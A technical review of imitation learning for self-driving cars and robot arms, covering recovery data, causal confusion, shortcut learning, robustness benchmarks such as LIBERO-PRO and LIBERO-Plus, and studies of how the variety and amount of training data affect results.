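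ChauffeurNet takes an overhead map, 80 metres square, as input instead of camera images. Separate software detects other road users and draws them on the map as boxes, along with the lanes, traffic lights and intended route. The network outputs the car's path for the next two seconds. The software can easily simulate a mistake by redrawing the map with the car in a different place, which avoids the distortions that caused errors in NVIDIA's networks.

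To create examples of recovery, the software takes a recorded path and keeps its start and end fixed. It moves the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, changes the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees, and fits a smooth curve through the three points. It discards curves too tight to drive but keeps those that hit another vehicle or leave the road. The altered examples count one-tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the network does not learn to swerve habitually.

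Copying a path that ends in a collision would be harmful, so Bansal and colleagues added penalties. The one for collisions is

(1/WH) × Σ B(x, y) × O(x, y)

where the map is W by H pixels, B is the predicted probability that the car will cover a pixel, and O is 1 if another road user covers that pixel and 0 if not. A similar penalty applies to leaving the road. On real recordings alone, the collision penalty would soon stop having any effect. The expert never crashed, so a network that predicts paths close to the expert's has almost no overlap left to penalise. The invented paths keep the penalty active throughout training.

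They then compared five versions in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each scenario. All five handled stop signs, red lights and simple lane following. The differences appeared in harder cases:

| Training | Collisions with a parked car | Recovery from a bad position on a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half | None |
| With invented paths | About half | At least the slower half |
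| With invented paths and penalties | About half | At least the slower half |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | About half | All |
| The same, with imitation ignored in a random half of examples | 10% | All |

The invented paths accounted for the first gains in recovery. The penalties had little visible effect on avoiding the parked car until the software switched off imitation completely for some examples. In those examples, the network could reduce its error only by avoiding collisions and staying on the intended path. But this last version did worse behind a slow car than the version with half-weight imitation. It twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road.

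With 20 variations, a 10% collision rate is two collisions, and in some variations the car started too fast for any driver to steer round the obstacle, so the ranking of the versions is more informative than the percentages. Open-loop testing gave the opposite ranking for the first and last versions. On 10,000 recorded examples, the first version, trained by imitation alone, predicted the expert's path more accurately than the last, although it drove much worse.

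The final version also drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. It could not make U-turns and was sometimes too aggressive in rare situations. They expected such cases to need exploration in a simulator, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo later tried this, using both imitation and reinforcement learning to train a controller on more than 100,000 miles (160,000 kilometres) of recorded city driving. The controller drove through recorded scenes in simulation, so its own actions produced the errors that ChauffeurNet's software had to generate artificially. The reward discouraged collisions and leaving the road, while imitation kept the driving close to what people do.

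The researchers sorted the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenes, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. A reward can be calculated for any position the car reaches, even if no driver was ever there, which helps most where demonstrations are scarce. But most failures in the hardest scenes remained, and the result comes from simulation.

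### Which situations each method covers

| Method | Situations it adds | Source of the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Altered views | Recorded scenes from a slightly different position or heading | Geometry |
| Noise during demonstrations | Small real errors near the expert's path | Expert, during the run |
| DAgger | Whatever the learner reaches in its own runs | Expert, usually afterwards |
| Takeovers | The learner's runs, from the moment the expert steps in | Expert, during the run |
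| Invented paths and penalties | Recorded scenes with the car out of place, including collisions | A fitted curve and the penalties |
| Reinforcement learning in recorded scenes | Whatever the learner reaches by trial and error in those scenes | A reward |

All of these methods start from a scene that somebody recorded or the learner encountered. They vary what the machine does in the scene, but they do not add new kinds of object, weather or road. If the recordings contain no mattress in the lane, there is no image of one to shift, and adding steering noise on an empty road will not create one. Experts who correct the learner will not cover mattresses if it never encounters one. Even ChauffeurNet's collision penalty applies only to objects that the detection software has drawn on the map. To train a controller on a mattress, someone would have to record one or build one in a simulator, which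 a later section covers.

Yoon and Seo similarly call it nearly impossible for recorded data to include everything that may vary in use. They propose learning during use, but this can begin only after the robot has met the new situation, so the first encounter depends on what the controller has already learned.

NVIDIA's team ran into this problem at a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017. They had prepared PilotNet with recordings of the demonstration course made in unusually rainy weather. When the sun came out, the car drove worse, and when the organisers changed the fences and banners around the course, it failed to stay in its lane. The training data included shifted and rotated views, but those showed the course in the rain with the old banners. The team recorded the course again in the new conditions and retrained the network on site, after which the car drove well for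 the rest of the event.

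## Why do controllers learn the wrong cues, and how do tests expose them?

Pomerleau trained one ALVINN network on drives in one direction along a dirt road, with a ditch on the right. The network steered well in that direction but swerved when the van drove the other way, with the ditch on its left. It had learned to steer by the ditch instead of the road.

The ditch was a shortcut, or spurious cue, which is a feature that predicts the expert's action in the training data but does not determine the right action. Any feature that predicts the driver's steering helps reduce the average training error. The ditch always ran beside the road in these recordings, so its position in the image predicted the steering about as well as the road's did.

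A simplified example shows why the recordings cannot settle the matter. Let x be the van's distance in metres to the right of its proper line. The network can judge x from the edge of the road or from the ditch, and it steers back to the left in proportion to

a × (x judged from the edge) + b × (x judged from the ditch)

On the training road the two judgements agree, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit the recordings perfectly. Suppose that on another road the ditch is one metre further out. Judged from the ditch, the van seems to be a metre further left than it is. The correction becomes ax + b(x − 1), or x − b, so the van settles where x = b. With b = 0 that is still the correct position, but with b = 0.8 it is 80 centimetres too far to the right.

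More hours on the same road would not distinguish a network that follows the ditch from one that follows the road edge, but a few minutes on a road with the ditch elsewhere would. Without data from such a road, a network may well rely on the cue that is easier to detect. A dark ditch can stand out more than the faint edge of a dirt road, just as roadside grass stood out more than thin lane markings before Pomerleau added structured noise.

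### When more information makes driving worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that extra sensor readings can make a controller worse. In its example, two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while network B's images have the dashboard masked out. Both have a low error on the recordings, but on the road only B brakes for pedestrians, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. This mistake is called causal confusion, where a controller treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause.

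Suppose the recordings have 30 frames a second and the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. The light is still off in the first frame of braking and still on in the first frame after the driver releases the pedal. A network that copies the light is therefore wrong in 2 of every 1,800 frames, for an accuracy of 99.9%. On the road, however, the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so the car never starts to brake.

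De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the controller's input in several standard problems. In the Atari game Pong, they drew it on the screen as a small number. Experts usually repeat their last action, so the number predicts the next one well. Controllers given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the performance of those without it, or never matched it. In Pong, the controller with the number had lower error on held-out recordings but earned lower scores in play.

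They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which one driving network received a history of the car's recent positions and another did not:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

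The number of collisions varied a lot between runs, so that difference is less certain than the others. Still, the network with the lower prediction error drove worse.

The cure that de Haan and colleagues propose is to find out by experiment which inputs matter:

1. Software compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, which should ideally stand for separate features such as the position of the ball.
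2. A single network learns to imitate the expert while the software hides a random selection of these numbers. The network is also told which numbers are hidden, so it learns a different controller for each selection.
3. The software tries out different selections in the environment and favours those that earn a higher total reward.

For Pong the list had 30 numbers, which can be selected in more than a billion ways, so the method estimates how much each number helps or harms instead of testing every combination. On two simple control problems, the method removed most of the harm within a few tens of trial runs. In Pong it did as well as a controller that used the same compression but had never seen the false cue.

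An expert can also supply the missing information by labelling selected situations. This approach needed far fewer labels than DAgger on the two control problems but didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they validated their solution only in fairly simple, artificial settings. For a real car, some trial runs would use controllers that ignore pedestrians, so the trials would have to take place in a simulator.

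Later methods need less experimentation. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only the machine's starting state and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. Their method needs no reward and no further questions to the expert, but they demonstrated it only on two small control problems. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case where the false cue is the expert's previous action. Its method needs only the recordings, because the engineer already knows which cue to suppress.

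### The car that doesn't start again

Engineers cannot always remove the misleading input, because the controller may need it. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a network in the CARLA driving simulator using camera images, a route command and the car's current speed. The network needed the speed to learn when to accelerate or brake, but with that input the car often stopped and never moved again, which they call the inertia problem.

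A controller can learn to stay stopped because a stopped car in the training data usually stays stopped. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while the software records ten frames a second. That produces about 300 frames in which the speed is zero and the driver isn't accelerating, and only a few in which the driver sets off from zero speed. A network that learns "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is right in almost all of these frames, whatever colour the light is. When that network drives and comes to a stop, the zero speed keeps it from setting off again.

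Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image as well as choose the action. Both tasks use the same image-processing layers, so these layers must pick up visible signs of how fast the car is likely to be going, such as traffic lights and the free space ahead. The network then depends less on the speed reading. The researchers measured the share of routes that the car completed, without a serious collision, in a town and weather that were both missing from the training data:

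| Traffic | Without speed estimation | With speed estimation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 13% | 24% |

The gain was large on empty roads but negligible in regular traffic. Codevilla and colleagues say the method is not a final solution because some cars still failed to restart.

Training on more recordings could make driving worse. On empty roads in the new town and weather, a network trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of routes, while one trained on 100 hours completed 55%. Collisions did not increase, but the share of routes on which the car ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%, which is what the inertia problem would produce. In the new town with familiar weather, however, the 100-hour network did slightly better, at 72% compared with 66%. Results also varied considerably with the random numbers used in training.

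The networks also reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the training recordings, although neither should affect whether a car brakes.

### Robot data in separate islands

Teams that train robot arms often combine recordings from many laboratories, but their controllers can still learn shortcuts. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found this in controllers trained on Open X-Embodiment, the largest public collection, which has more than a million recordings. In one simulated test, three controllers were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one laboratory's recordings. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from another laboratory's recordings.

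Xing and colleagues compared the first image of each recording across 27 of the smaller data sets in the collection. Images within each data set varied far less than those in ordinary photograph collections, and there was little overlap between data sets. A laboratory tends to keep the same table, camera position and list of tasks, so the background of an image reveals the laboratory, which narrows down the task. A controller can therefore do fairly well without using the instruction.

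They express the strength of this link as a number between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the camera view provides no information about the task and 1 if the view determines the task completely. For two data sets with no views or tasks in common, it equals

4/(C + 4)

where C measures the variety inside the two data sets. To calculate C, one adds up the entropies of the views and tasks in each. Entropy is 0 bits if there is only one possibility, 1 bit for two equally common ones and 2 bits for four.

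If each laboratory has one view and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four views and four tasks in every combination, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. The view still identifies the laboratory, but each laboratory now has four tasks, so the controller has to use the instruction to choose between them. The link disappears if both laboratories record the same views and tasks in the same proportions.

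To test these predictions in simulation, the team trained controllers on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own object positions and range of camera views. They then tested the controllers with the pairings swapped, so that objects in the first set's positions appeared from the second set's views. With too little variety within the sets, or too large a gap between them, the controllers performed the wrong task and never succeeded. Adding variety or narrowing the gap generally reduced these errors. But when the team increased the number of views from 2 to 10 and gave each task a view of its own, one controller's success rate dropped to zero because the additional views made it easier to identify the task without the instruction.

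A test of π0, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, gave similar results on a real robot arm. In the basic training data, one camera showed only the first of two objects, and another camera showed only the second. The test swapped these pairings. A higher shortcut score means the robot more often did the task associated with the camera instead of the one in the instruction.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
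|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from one camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus artificial images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |
| The same two objects, plus a third recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |

The third object connected the two data sets. It did not appear in the test tasks, but it gave the controller examples in which the camera did not determine the instruction. Both improved versions had more training images than the first, but more recordings with the original pairings could not have broken the link between camera and instruction. Xing and colleagues also used software to swap objects between images, which made π0 follow instructions better in simulation and on the real arm. They caution that their real-world tests were small and that they have not shown that altered images would work for a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment.

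### Changing the test

In most of these experiments, the researchers found the false cue by changing it while keeping everything else the same. Two groups applied the same idea to LIBERO, a widely used simulated test for robot arms. LIBERO has 40 tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Its test tasks match its training tasks except for tiny changes in where the objects start, and many vision-language-action models succeed in over 90% of attempts.

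Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings in *LIBERO-PRO*, their version of the test. They reported that success rates fell from over 90% to zero under some of these changes. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded after objects were moved, while the newer π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts. When they moved an object gradually, OpenVLA and π0 always failed once it was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, while π0.5 tolerated about twice that distance.

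Other changes did little harm. π0.5 averaged 96% with altered objects and 96% with reworded instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the models are severely sensitive to rewording. Zhou and colleagues argue that even these high scores are misleading, because the controllers barely use the information that changed. When the researchers replaced the instruction with random letters, a controller still put the salad dressing in the basket. It picked up a can of soup when they swapped that for the bottle of dressing, and closed its gripper on empty air when they removed the bottle.

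Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten controllers with seven kinds of change. Two of the controllers, both with high scores on the original test, had these success rates:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Position and angle of the fixed camera | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose of the robot | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
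| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Extra or moved objects | 77.1% | 70.4% |

Part of OpenVLA-OFT's advantage over less robust controllers came from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the hand. A version without this camera succeeded in only 16.8% of attempts after testers moved the fixed camera.

Fei and colleagues then checked whether the controllers used the instructions at all. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of ten tasks and much worse only on long tasks with several steps. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success rates dropped almost to zero, and the arms usually still reached for the soup.

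### Scores in 2026

Newer controllers handle the changes in LIBERO-Plus much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all the changes, compared with 98.2% on the original test. It reached 96.2% with a changed starting pose, which had reduced π0 to 6.6% a year earlier. The paper acknowledges that its method does not solve changes of camera view or large rearrangements of the objects. Two other controllers, neither trained on the altered scenes, lost more than ΔWAM did. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports a drop from 99.0% to 82.5%, and *RoboSeed* (2026) measured a drop from 96.8% to 80.0% for the controller ABot-M0.

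Progress on LIBERO-PRO is less even. The table compares π0.5 with two controllers from 2026, one from *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) and one from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026):

| Change | π0.5 | HABILIS Brain 0 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of objects | 96.0% | 71.9% | 60.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 95.8% | 93.0% | 73.3% |
| Positions of objects swapped | 20.8% | 18.1% | 57.5% |
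| Different task in the same scene | 0.8% | 21.5% | 57.4% |
| Average | 53.3% | 51.1% | 62.1% |

HABILIS Brain 0 and π0.5 have almost the same average, but HABILIS Brain 0 can sometimes carry out a different task in a familiar scene, while π0.5 almost never can. The reasoning model is the weakest on the easier changes and by far the best on the harder ones. It is also less reliable on the original tasks, where the published averages imply a success rate of about 74%. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) argues for publishing the full table, not just the averages, because each type of change tests a different weakness.

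Some systems that use explicit programs or skills score higher still. *SCOPE* (2026), which uses a language model to edit robot programs, succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts on ten object-moving tasks after the positions changed. *ASPIRE* (2026), a language-model agent that builds up a set of robot skills, averaged 95% on the same group when the task changed. On another group it averaged 45%, and it never opened the middle drawer. These systems work differently from a network that turns images directly into movements, so their scores don't show that such networks have stopped using shortcuts.

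All of these 2026 scores come from simulation. The evidence from real robots is much more limited, and the tests on the two-camera arm involved only a few objects.

### Memorisation or an unfair test?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that controllers with high LIBERO scores have largely memorised movements and layouts. But a low score on an altered test that moves the camera is not evidence of memorisation, because the test demands a skill the controller was never taught. Once the camera has moved, the same image calls for a different movement, as it does after a garage refits a car's camera, and LIBERO's demonstrations give the controller no way to learn the correction. The low score is still a useful warning to anyone who might knock the camera.

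The defence is weaker when objects change places. The robot has already gripped the bottle, and a person who had learned the task would reach for it in its new place. But if the bottle is always in nearly the same place in the demonstrations, a controller cannot learn from them whether to reach for the bottle or for that spot, just as ALVINN could not learn from its recordings whether to follow the road or the ditch. The failure is therefore evidence about LIBERO's demonstrations as much as about the design of the controllers.

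Tests that use random letters as the instruction are also weak evidence. No demonstration showed the robot refusing an instruction, and if a scene has only one familiar task, doing that task is a sensible guess. The tomato sauce test is more convincing because the arms usually reached for something else even though the instruction was clear and the object was in view. The reasoning model's 57% on changed tasks also shows that a controller whose robot training came only from LIBERO can do some of them, although this model also had knowledge from other training.

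*RageVLA* (2026) points out that LIBERO-PRO contains two different tests of position, only one of which counts towards its leaderboard, so two papers may report a "position" score for different tests. The leaderboard test swaps one object with another and has no setting for how far an object moves. The change-of-surroundings test moves each task to a living-room table, but five of the long tasks already take place there and stay exactly the same.

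The tests will also become less informative as developers train on similar changes. A controller that has practised with hundreds of camera positions may score well on LIBERO-Plus and still fail under a change the test doesn't include. Even though its controller had no such practice, *HABILIS Brain 0* does not treat its LIBERO-PRO results as evidence that the controller would work in new environments or on other robots, because the altered tasks all come from the same original benchmark.

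## Does the variety of training data matter more than the amount?

The LIBERO controllers needed more varied data to cope with moved objects, and more recordings of the same scenes would not have helped. Robot recordings can vary in the place, the object, the task, the robot's body and the person giving the demonstration. Experiments have found large benefits from some of these kinds of variety, doubtful benefits from others, and harm from at least one.

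### The same number of demonstrations in more places

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of places and objects separately from the number of demonstrations. People recorded the tasks using a hand-held gripper with a camera, so they could work in any room without a robot. One task was to tip a capped bottle over a mug and then stand the bottle on a coaster. The other was to pick up a computer mouse and put it on its pad, facing forwards. A separate controller learned each task by behaviour cloning.

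In the central experiment, the team recorded each task in 32 places, with a different object and about 110 usable demonstrations in each. They trained controllers on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the places, using all or only some of the demonstrations from each. In closed-loop tests, a real robot arm attempted the task in eight new places with new objects. The team shuffled the order of the controllers so that testers could not favour one. Testers awarded up to three points for each step, and the team converted the total to a score between 0 and 1.

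The published scores include four controllers for each task that trained on about 450 demonstrations in total, spread over different numbers of places:

| Places, each with its own object | Demonstrations per place | Score, pouring | Score, mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | About 56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | About 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | About 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

In the mouse task, spreading the same number of demonstrations over eight times as many places more than doubled the score. The pouring score improved less and did not rise with the last doubling of places, perhaps because pouring requires more precision and 14 demonstrations per place are too few.

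Adding demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8 places, the mouse controller scored 0.62 after about 28 demonstrations per place and 0.56 after about 110. Lin and colleagues estimate that the gains end at roughly 50 demonstrations per place, or 400 for 8 places and 1,600 for 32. They expect harder tasks to need more.

They then tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In eight new places, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding the towel and 90% at unplugging the charger. Each figure comes from only 40 attempts, and results were poor in some places despite the high averages. The pouring controller, for example, succeeded in 85% of attempts overall but only 40% at one location.

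The method also relied on the variety in a large collection of ordinary images, from which the image-processing part of the network had already learned. When the team started that part from random values instead, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Data from thirty-two rooms was therefore enough to adapt a pretrained network, but far too little to train one from scratch.

### What each further gain costs

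In these experiments, the gap between a controller's score and a perfect 1 roughly followed a power law, which means that the gap shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of places doubles. For the mouse task, a line fitted to the logarithms of the published scores gives

gap ≈ 1.26 × N^(−0.68)

where N is the number of places, each with its own object. Doubling N multiplies the gap by 2^(−0.68), or about 0.62, so every doubling removes about 38% of the remaining gap. But each doubling costs twice as much as the one before. Going from 10 places to 20 takes 10 new places, while going from 500 to 1,000 takes 500.

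| Target score | Places needed | Demonstrations at 50 per place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 41 | 2,050 |
| 0.95 | 113 | 5,650 |
| 0.975 | 312 | 15,600 |
| 0.99 | 1,191 | 59,550 |

The step from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 72 more places. The much smaller step from 0.975 to 0.99 takes 879.

Lin and colleagues also predict that reaching a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, but they have not tested this. The prediction extends a line through six points far beyond the last one, and the line is only approximate even within their range. It gives an impossible gap of 1.26 for a single place, and a gap of 0.12 for 32 places, where the measured gap was 0.08. The formula also assumes that enough places would reduce the gap to zero, but more places may not fix some failures, such as those caused by an object too slippery for the gripper.

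The same calculation for the other experiments shows how much of the gap each doubling removed:

| What doubled | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, all in one place | 39% | 38% |
| Places, all with one object | 44% | 28% |
| Places, each with its own object | 33% | 38% |

When the training data included few objects or places, controllers handled new objects better than new places. Controllers trained with eight objects scored about 0.8 on new objects in both tasks, while those trained in eight places scored 0.69 and 0.60 in new places.

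### Robots in unfamiliar homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a report from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a vision-language-action model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but these supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, images and text from the web, and descriptions of the steps in a task.

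To measure the effect of the number of homes, the team trained versions on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version used the same number of distinct samples, so the amount of this data could not explain differences in performance. The team then tested the robots in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed. Average performance in these closed-loop tests generally rose with the number of locations.

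The team also trained a version on recordings from the test rooms. The version trained on 104 other locations did about as well, so with that many locations, there was little benefit to training on the test rooms. Both versions were also trained on the other data sources. Without those sources, controllers performed much worse, even when trained on recordings from the test rooms.

The team removed the sources one at a time to see which mattered. Removing either the recordings of fixed arms in other homes or the laboratory recordings of various robots significantly reduced performance on the household tasks. Removing the web data made no significant difference to those tasks, but it made the robot worse at picking out requested objects of kinds missing from its robot data, such as a funnel or safety goggles. Another important source was a small set of examples in which people told the robot,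 step by step, what to do next. Each removal reduced both the amount and the variety of the data, however, so these comparisons show which sources were useful but not whether amount or variety made them useful.

The final tests were in three real homes, where the robots did about as well as in the mock rooms. The scores give credit for partial success, so moving half the dishes to the sink counts as about 50%. The homes and objects were new to the robots, but the kinds of task were familiar from training. Black and colleagues report persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard to open. Sometimes the robot opened and closed a drawer repeatedly instead of finishing the job.

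Physical Intelligence ran all these tests itself. Lin and colleagues also tested their own controllers, but they are university and institute researchers who don't sell robots. In the independent LIBERO-PRO test, π0.5 did much worse when objects swapped positions, which shows that a model with varied earlier training can still depend on a fixed layout. This doesn't contradict the results from the homes, because LIBERO-PRO used a simulator and nearly identical training scenes.

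The 2026 scores on such simulated tests are also weaker evidence of how a robot will perform in a new home than a trial in one would be. Gao and colleagues (2026) still count generalisation among the fundamental challenges for robots that learn.

### Places or skills?

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, compared variety of places with variety of skills. They made three training sets of equal size from AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million demonstrations from a single type of robot, and trained a controller on each. They then trained all three controllers further on the same four test tasks, including folding shorts and making a sandwich, before running closed-loop tests on a real robot.

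| First training set | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| A tenth of the settings | 0.33 |
| A tenth of the tasks, chosen as the most relevant | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings of every task | 0.46 |

The broadest set gave the best result even though only 59% of its recordings involved the skills that the test tasks required, compared with 71% in the set chosen for relevance.

Restricting the settings lowered the score by 0.13 compared with the broadest set, and restricting the tasks lowered it by 0.08 or 0.09, both in tests with distracting objects in view and in tests with new objects and surroundings. Shi and colleagues conclude that variety of settings matters more than variety of skills. But the comparison is uneven because the tasks kept were the most relevant ones, which probably made up for some of the lost variety, while the settings kept were chosen at random. If the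 tasks had also been chosen at random, the difference might have been smaller or even reversed.

More data still helped when the variety was already wide. The average score rose from 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations to 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. But at the fitted exponent of −0.08, halving the remaining gap would take several thousand times as many demonstrations. This exponent isn't directly comparable with the −0.68 for places in the mouse task, because most of these demonstrations showed tasks that weren't in the test.

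### Pooling recordings from different robots

Researchers can get varied data quickly by combining what many laboratories have already recorded. Open X-Embodiment, the collection whose separate laboratory data sets encouraged shortcuts, pools recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Shi and colleagues put its size at 2.4 million recordings. DROID, another large data set, covers 564 scenes in 52 buildings.

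Differences between robots' bodies make learning harder. A long arm and a short one need different joint angles to move the hand ten centimetres forward, and their cameras may be in different positions. Shi and colleagues point out that removing DROID from OpenVLA's training data produced a better controller. That result alone does not show which feature of DROID made the controller worse.

Shi and colleagues tested whether a controller needs to learn from many robots before it can adapt to a new one. They trained one version of a controller on Open X-Embodiment and another on AgiBot World, which contains data from a single robot. Both versions then trained on the same demonstrations from a different robot arm in simulation. The multi-robot version performed slightly better with 125 demonstrations per task, the two were level at 250, and the single-robot version performed better with more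 than 250. This was surprising because, of the two datasets, only Open X-Embodiment contains recordings of the arm used in the test.

On a real two-armed robot, the single-robot version also scored higher on average, 0.43 compared with 0.38. It was ahead on four of the five tasks but well behind on folding shorts.

These closed-loop results show that a controller can adapt to a new body without having trained on many others. AgiBot World also has more uniform cameras and quality checks than Open X-Embodiment, so the results don't show that mixing bodies is harmful. Four of the paper's ten authors work for AgiBot, which makes the robot the data comes from.

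π0.5 became worse without data from other robots, which seems to conflict with the other study, but that data also covered additional places and tasks. The fixed arms were lighter and easier to transport than the wheeled robots, so the company had taken them to a wider range of homes, and the laboratory recordings added other tasks. A plausible reading of both studies is that data from another robot is useful for the new places and tasks it contains, while the difference in body is a drawback.

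### When demonstrators work at different speeds

People also vary in how they do a task. Shi and colleagues distinguish differences in path from differences in speed. One person might reach round a jug from the left and another from the right. Both paths are useful because the robot may later find one blocked. If both people take the same path but one moves twice as fast, the controller receives conflicting examples with little benefit.

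The conflict arises because many controllers predict a chunk of actions of fixed length. Suppose a chunk has ten steps, and in those ten steps a slow demonstrator moves the hand 5 centimetres while a fast one moves it 14. If both start from the same image, the controller has to learn two different chunks for it.

Shi and colleagues trained a small network to predict the typical speed for each image, and adjusted the demonstrations to match it. If the typical movement is 7 centimetres in ten steps, the software takes the first 14 steps of the slow demonstration or the first 5 of the fast one. Both cover 7 centimetres, and the software squeezes or stretches them to ten steps. The controller still learns to slow down for delicate work, because the typical speed depends on the image.

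Adjusting the speeds throughout training raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as the researchers got from 2.5 times as much data. However, the method requires a robot that can follow the altered movements accurately. Lin and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution, which is to agree on a standard way and speed of doing the task before recording starts. They also advise starting each demonstration with the gripper at a different height and angle, because a controller trained without this variety works only from certain positions.

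### Rare events or ordinary miles?

Driving companies can collect far more data than robotics teams. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 networks on 447,000 hours of human driving for *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). The networks received a map and the positions of road users, not camera images, and predicted how the traffic would move. In open-loop tests, prediction error fell steadily as the team used more computing power for training.

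For the closed-loop test, the team adapted the networks to drive along a given route in simulation. Some other road users repeated their recorded movements, and others reacted to the car. A 30-second drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures also fell with more training.

Open-loop and closed-loop results therefore improved together, unlike in the ChauffeurNet experiments, where the version with better predictions drove worse. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons disagreed because the networks had different designs and training goals. Their own networks differed mainly in scale.

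The study does not show whether variety or amount was responsible, because the size of the networks and the number of examples grew together. According to the fitted formulas, the best use of ten times as much computing is to train a network about 4.3 times larger on about 2.8 times as many examples. Waymo had also filtered the recordings to make them varied, so additional examples added new situations as well as more hours.

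Finding rare situations takes a lot of driving. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a Waymo data set of about 12 hours of situations that occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. If that percentage refers to driving time and covers all these situations together, a car would have to drive for more than 40,000 hours to encounter 12 hours of them.

Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report that a small increase in long-tail data significantly improved driving in the matching scenarios. Their open-loop and closed-loop tests gave inconsistent results about the value of more data, so they studied its distribution instead of its volume. In their summary of the results, they don't specify which test or tests showed the long-tail gain, so it is uncertain evidence about closed-loop driving.

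*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares ways of choosing training data from a larger pool. Its measure, EPDMS, combines nine checks on whether the planned driving follows rules. *WOD-E2E* classes an earlier version of this measure as open-loop. In the table, the smallest amount of data counts as 1:

| Amount of data | Random choice | Scenes where the network is least certain | MOSAIC |
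|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.66 | 84.50 | 85.85 |
| 2 | 85.45 | 84.84 | 86.75 |
| 4 | 86.69 | 86.07 | 88.11 |
| 8 | 87.41 | 86.69 | 88.99 |
| 16 | 88.62 | 87.75 | 89.98 |

MOSAIC, the paper's own method, accounts for how the score grows as data is added. The data it selected always produced a better score than twice as much randomly chosen data, although in one case by only 0.06 points. Choosing the scenes where the network's output was most uncertain worked slightly worse than choosing at random, possibly because such scenes include unpredictable human decisions that teach it little. A set of only strange events may also contain too little normal driving.

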